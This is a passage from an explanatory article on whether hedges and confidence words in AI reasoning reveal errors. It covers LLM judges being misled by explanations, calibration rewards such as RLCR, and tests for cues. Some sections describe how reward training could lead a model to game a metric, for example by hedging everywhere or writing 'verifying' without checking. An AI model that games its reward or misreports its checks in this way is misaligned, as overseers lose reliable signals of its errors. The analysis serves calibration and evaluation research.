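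The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the program raised hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words but changed boosters by only about 2 per 1,000. Words inserted by rule can also read awkwardly, especially a "clearly" next to a "may", which could explain part of the drop after both kinds of insertion. Awkward wording can't explain the main result, because Claude Opus 5 wrote both full versions as fluent text.

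Comparing the rewritten papers with the originals also suggests a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions scored below the originals with all six models, while the confident versions scored above them with only two. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, even the confident versions scored below the originals. The rewriting removed every mention of an appendix, which may have lowered scores by making the papers look less complete.

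### More lenient or less able to tell

If a judge rejects fewer wrong answers, it may have become more lenient towards all answers, or it may have become worse at telling right from wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separate the two. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an explanation supporting the answer. These are the average rejection rates:

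| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. The signal detection measures used earlier for "wait" also apply here, with rejection of a wrong answer as a hit and rejection of a right one as a false alarm. When calculated from the average rates, sensitivity barely changes with a plain justification, from 0.54 to 0.61. The response criterion rises from 0.46 to 0.84, so the judges needed much more evidence of an error before rejecting an answer. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also concluded that the judges became more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong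 ones.

Most of this change doesn't show in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 percentage points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But someone who relies on a judge to catch errors would miss about 13 of every 42 that it caught before.

Confident or emotive language doesn't seem to have caused the leniency. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how rhetorical each one was, and these ratings had no correlation with how many wrong answers the judges let through. Generic explanations without specific support made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. The judges were therefore responding to more than tone, because the content had to support the proposed answer. However, the judges often accepted support that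 the image contradicted.

Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. Explanations had the largest effect on open-weight models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points, so choosing a better judge may avoid much of the problem.

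Instructions to a judge can separately affect how lenient it is and how well it distinguishes flawed explanations from sound ones. Park and colleagues gave a judge model the same kinds of moral explanation that people had read. When they asked only whether there was an error, it flagged 31% of omissions and 20% of sound explanations. When they defined the three error types, it distinguished the two much better, flagging 79% of omissions and still only 20% of sound explanations. When they told it to look for missing premises, the rates rose to 90% and 50%. This made the judge stricter but its flags less informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of about 4.

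### Errors that remain after restyling

If a judge's mistakes came mainly from wording, rewriting every text in the same style would fix most of them. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval*, using mathematics exam answers written by high-school students. Four models graded 224 answers using the official scoring rules, and their scores were at least two points off for 26% to 49% of the answers. A second human grader marked 50 of the answers, and all of those scores were less than two points from the first grader's.

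The researchers took 72 answers that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and had a model rewrite them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 of them (88.9%) and gave the exact score for only two. Even this small improvement could be partly chance, because the researchers chose answers the judge had graded badly, and some scores would probably have improved on a second grading without any rewriting.

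Many of the mistakes concerned the mathematics, so removing the influence of style would not fix them. Among 64 serious disagreements by Gemini 3 Pro, the most common were over how heavily to penalize an error, often because the model gave partial credit for missing logic. In another 20 cases, it was too lenient about gaps such as a missing condition.

This is consistent with the peer-review results, because a judge can be sensitive to hedges and also have trouble following an unusual argument. Mao and colleagues restyled only answers that a judge had already misgraded, so they can't show how many correct grades would have changed with different wording. They also standardized the general presentation rather than hedges and boosters in particular.

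### When judges supply the training reward

Developers also use judges to score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. If a judge gives hedged answers lower scores, training makes hedges rarer whether or not the reasoning improves.

A common form of reinforcement learning also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If training reaches the best balance between the two, and the answers stay the same apart from their hedges, the result is:

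Odds of a hedge after training = odds before training × e^(−gap ÷ β)

The gap is the number of points a response loses for hedging, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With a gap of 0.4 and a β of 0.2, the odds of a hedge fall to about 14% of their original value.

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, hedges appeared in 40% of the 200 wrong answers and 20% of the 800 right ones. After this training, they would appear in about 8% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. A hedge would be slightly better evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 instead of 2, but a detector that flags hedges would catch about 17 errors instead of 80. The judge's average score would also rise by about 0.08, so a developer who used the same judge to measure progress would see an improvement even though the same answers would still be wrong.

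Training a model on judges' verdicts could also reward it for justifying its answers whether or not they are right. On average, the judges in the study by Cai and colleagues accepted 57.6% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 70.3% when it came with a plain justification.

None of these judge studies trained a model on the judges' scores, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strong its effect would be. Rewards based on an answer key don't directly create this incentive. Reward models don't all favor the same wording. An early study found that they scored hedged text lower, but polite hedges became more common when Baldo and colleagues trained their counseling model. Human raters may not always penalize hedges, since tone made little difference to trust in the experiment by Park and colleagues. To predict whether training will increase or reduce hedging, a developer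 would have to score the same answers with and without hedges, using the judge that supplies the reward.

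## What would make such words informative

A model can write "perhaps" as easily as "clearly", so neither word proves anything by itself. Economists have shown that when a speaker can say anything with equal ease, whether listeners can learn from the words depends on what the speaker gains by using them. For a language model, that gain comes from the rewards used in training.

### When a costless word can carry information

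Some signals are informative because they are hard to fake. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how able the applicant is. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and more able workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs less able workers 1 and more able workers 0.5.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able applicant who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less able applicant who studies nets only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off not studying. The employer can then infer ability from education, even though education makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

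Hedges and confidence words would be informative if they were harder to produce after a broken argument than after a sound one. They don't meet this condition, because "definitely" is just as easy to write in either case. A calculation that another program can rerun comes closer, since it is harder to produce for a false result.

Words can be informative even when there is no direct penalty for using them falsely. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she gains by describing her ability truthfully, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the claim is uninformative. When there is no direct penalty for false use, a word therefore informs the reader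 only if the writer does better by using it truthfully.

A writer's interests often match the reader's only in part. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that the writer then reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that communication is more informative when their interests are closer. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives a formula for a simple case that can be applied to hedges. Suppose a model's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that its training rewards it most when readers' confidence is 10 percentage points higher than its own, and that readers know this.

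At most two words can then keep separate meanings. One covers confidence below 30%, which readers take as 15% on average, and the other covers everything above, which they take as 65%. A model with exactly 30% confidence does best if readers believe 40%, which is 25 points from either reading, so both words serve it equally well. A bias of 5 points allows at most three separate meanings, and with a bias of 25 points or more every word means the same. This might partly explain why Liu and Cohan found only a few distinct levels of confidence behind the hedges of larger models, although the models could also have learned such broad categories from human writing.

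This theory can be useful even if a model doesn't plan its wording, because training makes rewarded wording more common. But the right incentive isn't always enough. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the company ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and the company then has no reason to listen. The writer and reader also need to agree on what the words mean.

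### What happens when the word itself earns the reward

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. A hedge can help detect errors as long as it depends on something connected with errors, such as doubt. If training rewards the hedge itself, the model can earn the reward by hedging everywhere.

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, hedges appeared in 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Suppose training adds 0.8 points for a hedge, and β, the strength of the pull towards the model's original behaviour, is 0.2. The odds of a hedge then rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55, by the formula used earlier for a penalty. Hedges now appear in 97% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.04, so a hedge is almost no evidence of an error, although the few answers without one are more reliable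 than before. A penalty instead makes hedges too rare to flag many errors.

More elaborate counts have the same weakness. If training rewarded a low hedge-to-verify ratio, the measure used in *SELFDOUBT*, a model could cut the score of a trace with six hedges from 6 to 1 by writing "verifying" five times without checking anything. Developers who want a word to stay informative should therefore reward what it is supposed to report rather than the use of the word.

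### How a reward can favor honest confidence

When a model states its confidence as a number, the Brier score penalizes it by the squared difference between that number and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, the penalty is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. The average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it states 90%, the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, for a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q:

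Average penalty = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. In the signalling example's terms, the model has no bias.

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6 whether it states 60% confidence, 90% or none at all, so other influences determine how confident it sounds.

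A reward for calibration alone has a different flaw. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Their method, RLCR, therefore gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The table compares the average rewards:

| What the model does | Correctness only | Calibration only | Both (RLCR) |
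|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer and states 90% | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the combined reward, an honest model averages p², so it also scores higher by finding an answer more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this combination favors both accuracy and honest confidence, but some other penalties that favor honesty would not work. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer would average about −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would again be the better choice.

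### What this training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained it separately on mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

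| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
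| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | Correctness | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

When a model was trained on correctness alone, its stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with RLCR made stated confidence informative with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, however, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

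RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a confidence score. When the researchers asked the model trained only on correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left the analysis out of the RLCR model's responses, that model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a model can write about its uncertainty without becoming much better calibrated.

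Later methods change what the model has to match. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong outcome with a calibrated target based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different possibilities. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state separate confidences for its reasoning and its answer. The reward penalizes a gap between the two and, when the answer is wrong, also penalizes confidence in the reasoning.

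On questions unlike those in training, their method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54. The model's stated confidence was closer to its overall accuracy but still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the method improved on RLCR in both measures, reducing the error from 0.22 to 0.17 and raising the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69.

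The added terms also weaken the incentive to state confidence honestly. If both had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating about 54%. A small understatement may be harmless in a model that tends to be overconfident, but the combined reward loses the Brier score's guarantee that stating the true probability is the best strategy.

### Matching hedges to measured confidence

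These methods train models to state numbers, while most readers see words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to choose the words after the model has answered. It needs no further training of the model, and works in four steps:

1. The system samples 20 responses to a question, groups them by meaning and picks a response from the largest group. The share of responses in that group is one measure of the model's confidence.
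2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects this measure. If the model is usually overconfident, 14 matching responses out of 20 might become a confidence of 50% instead of 70%.
3. The system searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that readers would interpret as closest to the corrected confidence. Each entry also records how much interpretations vary, because two phrases can both suggest 50% on average while readers agree much more about one of them.
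4. Another language model rewrites the response using these phrases.

This addresses the need for a shared meaning, because the system chooses "possibly" based on how readers are expected to interpret it, rather than because the model wrote it.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open-weight models on exam questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite common misconceptions. When the correction formula came from the same dataset as the test questions, the rewritten responses had 45% to 59% less calibration error than the originals. When it came from a different dataset, the reduction was 30% to 62%. Telling the models to hedge worked much less well.

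The "readers" in these tests were three language models. The researchers compared the models' judgments with a set of human ones, but the same models helped build the phrase list and then scored the rewritten text, which could make the results look better than they would with new readers. A phrase list that suits one group of readers may also mislead another.

The method depends on how good the original confidence measure is. Agreement among samples was the best of the three measures Yeh and colleagues tried, but it requires 20 responses to each question. If the measure barely separates right answers from wrong ones, careful wording can't fix that, as Poelitz and colleagues found in their puzzle game.

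### Why a calibrated hedge still isn't a check on the argument

Suppose a model believes that a number ending in 1 is never prime. Ten numbers between 300 and 400 end in 1, and eight of them are not prime, so the rule gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the model says "probably" and readers take that to mean 80%, its hedges are perfectly calibrated for these questions, even though every one of its arguments is invalid.

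Conversely, a model that reasons soundly from a half-remembered fact should hedge its conclusion.

The Brier reward can't distinguish these cases, because it compares stated confidence only with the answer key, not with the reasoning. Lee and Lee ask for confidence in the reasoning, but their reward also depends only on whether the answer is right. It would penalize confidence in valid steps that started from a false premise. They used a language model to judge the reasoning when they evaluated their method, and acknowledge that such judgments can be wrong.

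Hedges and confidence words could indicate whether a reasoning step is valid if training rewarded the model for matching them to reliable labels of each step's validity. In arithmetic, a program could produce these labels by redoing every calculation. For most other arguments, someone would first have to find a reliable way to judge the steps, which is harder, and could then often use those judgments directly instead of the model's words.

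### Testing a cue before relying on it

Anyone who wants to use a cue should first work out how informative it needs to be. Suppose 20% of a model's answers rest on faulty reasoning. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always reveals any fault, while a missed fault causes 20 minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 25%. The cue therefore has to raise the odds of a fault from 1:4 to more than 1:3, which requires a likelihood ratio above 1.33. If missed faults caused much more work, checking every answer would be better than relying on the cue.

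The cue should then go through these tests:

| Test | Result that would justify use |
|---|---|
| Measure the cue on the exact model and task | The likelihood ratio is above the required value, even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval |
| Compare attempts at the same question | The cue separates flawed attempts from sound ones, with an AUROC clearly above 0.5 |
| Plant known errors | The likelihood ratio is above the required value for each kind of error the detector is supposed to catch |
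| Remove the final answer | The AUROC changes by no more than chance would explain |
| Reword the text | The flags follow the flaws, not the wording |
| Retest after every model update | The same threshold still gives a likelihood ratio above the required value |

The first test needs people to judge the reasoning itself, ideally without knowing whether the answer is right. The texts must not have been used to choose the words or the threshold. About 190 flawed texts are enough to measure a hit rate near 40% to within 7 points, and measuring the false-alarm rate takes a similar number of sound texts. Measuring how well length alone predicts flaws would also help show whether the cue is only an indirect way of counting words.

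A cue that passes the first test but fails on repeated attempts at the same question may still help find hard questions, but it shouldn't be used to decide which of two answers to trust.

Planted errors should include missing conditions and unsupported conclusions as well as wrong sums. They may be easier to notice than natural ones, so good results on them can't replace the first test.

A word count can't pass the rewording test if an editor can change the words it counts, as in the three versions of the price-cut argument. Even a cue that passes every other test is therefore suitable only for unedited model output. For that use, testers can instead reword the questions and instructions and check that the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay about the same.

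Changing the standing instructions or the limit on response length can affect wording as much as a model update can, so developers should retest after those changes too. If the likelihood ratio has fallen below the required value, the old threshold is no longer justified. Developers should also keep the cue out of the training reward, or it may stop working, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Other signals and the failure they share

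Even a cue that passes these tests may not be the best option. The length of a reasoning trace is easy to measure and needs no word list. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that longer traces were more likely to end in wrong answers. For OpenThinker2-32B, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.73 across ten datasets.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for counting words. The count of the best single word on each dataset averaged 0.72, almost as much as length, and that word was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The researchers chose each word from 50 candidates after seeing the results, so the average is somewhat inflated. The combined count of all 50 candidates closely tracked length, with a typical rank correlation above 0.8.

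Length was still informative when Devic and colleagues compared mathematics questions of similar difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole result. But another model had rated the difficulty, and questions with the same rating may still differ in difficulty. Length was a much weaker signal before the models had reasoning training, and it tended to work worse on questions that the models usually got wrong.

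Measuring agreement across samples takes more compute because the model has to answer repeatedly. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) instead reworded a factual statement in five ways and combined the model's agreement across the versions with its probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the calibration error from 0.086 with one wording to 0.048.

The model's token probabilities can also show how its uncertainty changes over a trace. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured the average uncertainty early, midway and late in each trace, and how steadily it fell. In correct traces it tended to fall more steeply and less evenly. A simple classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 for five small models on grade-school mathematics, but 0.52 to 0.80 on logic puzzles. The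 method needs token probabilities and examples with known answers, and some of its features require extra computation at every step. However, it can give an early warning: in the best case, its AUROC reached 0.80 after only 300 tokens.

The most direct option is to check the reasoning steps. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had a model read a finished trace, look for flaws and give a new confidence in the answer. In one trace, a model had guessed from the artist's age that an art commission dated from 1961, and stated 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969, and after the review the confidence fell to 20%. Reviewing traces this way improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at finding flaws.

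| Signal | Extra cost | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the best single word | None | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Trace length | None | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Agreement across samples | About ten responses per question | 0.74 on average in *SELFDOUBT* |
| Shape of token-level uncertainty | Token probabilities and labeled examples | 0.73 to 0.81 on mathematics, 0.52 to 0.80 on logic |
| Second reading of the steps | At least one more model response | Mei and colleagues measured calibration instead |

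The figures come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little. They all measure how well a signal detects wrong answers, not invalid arguments. Only the last signal in the table depends on reading the argument.

Combining signals can help. When Devic and colleagues added trace length to the models' stated confidence, the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 comparisons for their larger reasoning models.

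But combining these signals does little to catch an error that the model makes confidently every time. If a model has learned that spiders have six legs, it may say so in all 20 samples, after a short trace, with high token probabilities and no "maybe". The same model may accept the false premise on a second reading for the same reason. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong, and that more reasoning made them even more confident on questions they got wrong. Catching such an error requires a check against something other than what the model has learned, such as a reference book, a calculation or a person who knows the subject.
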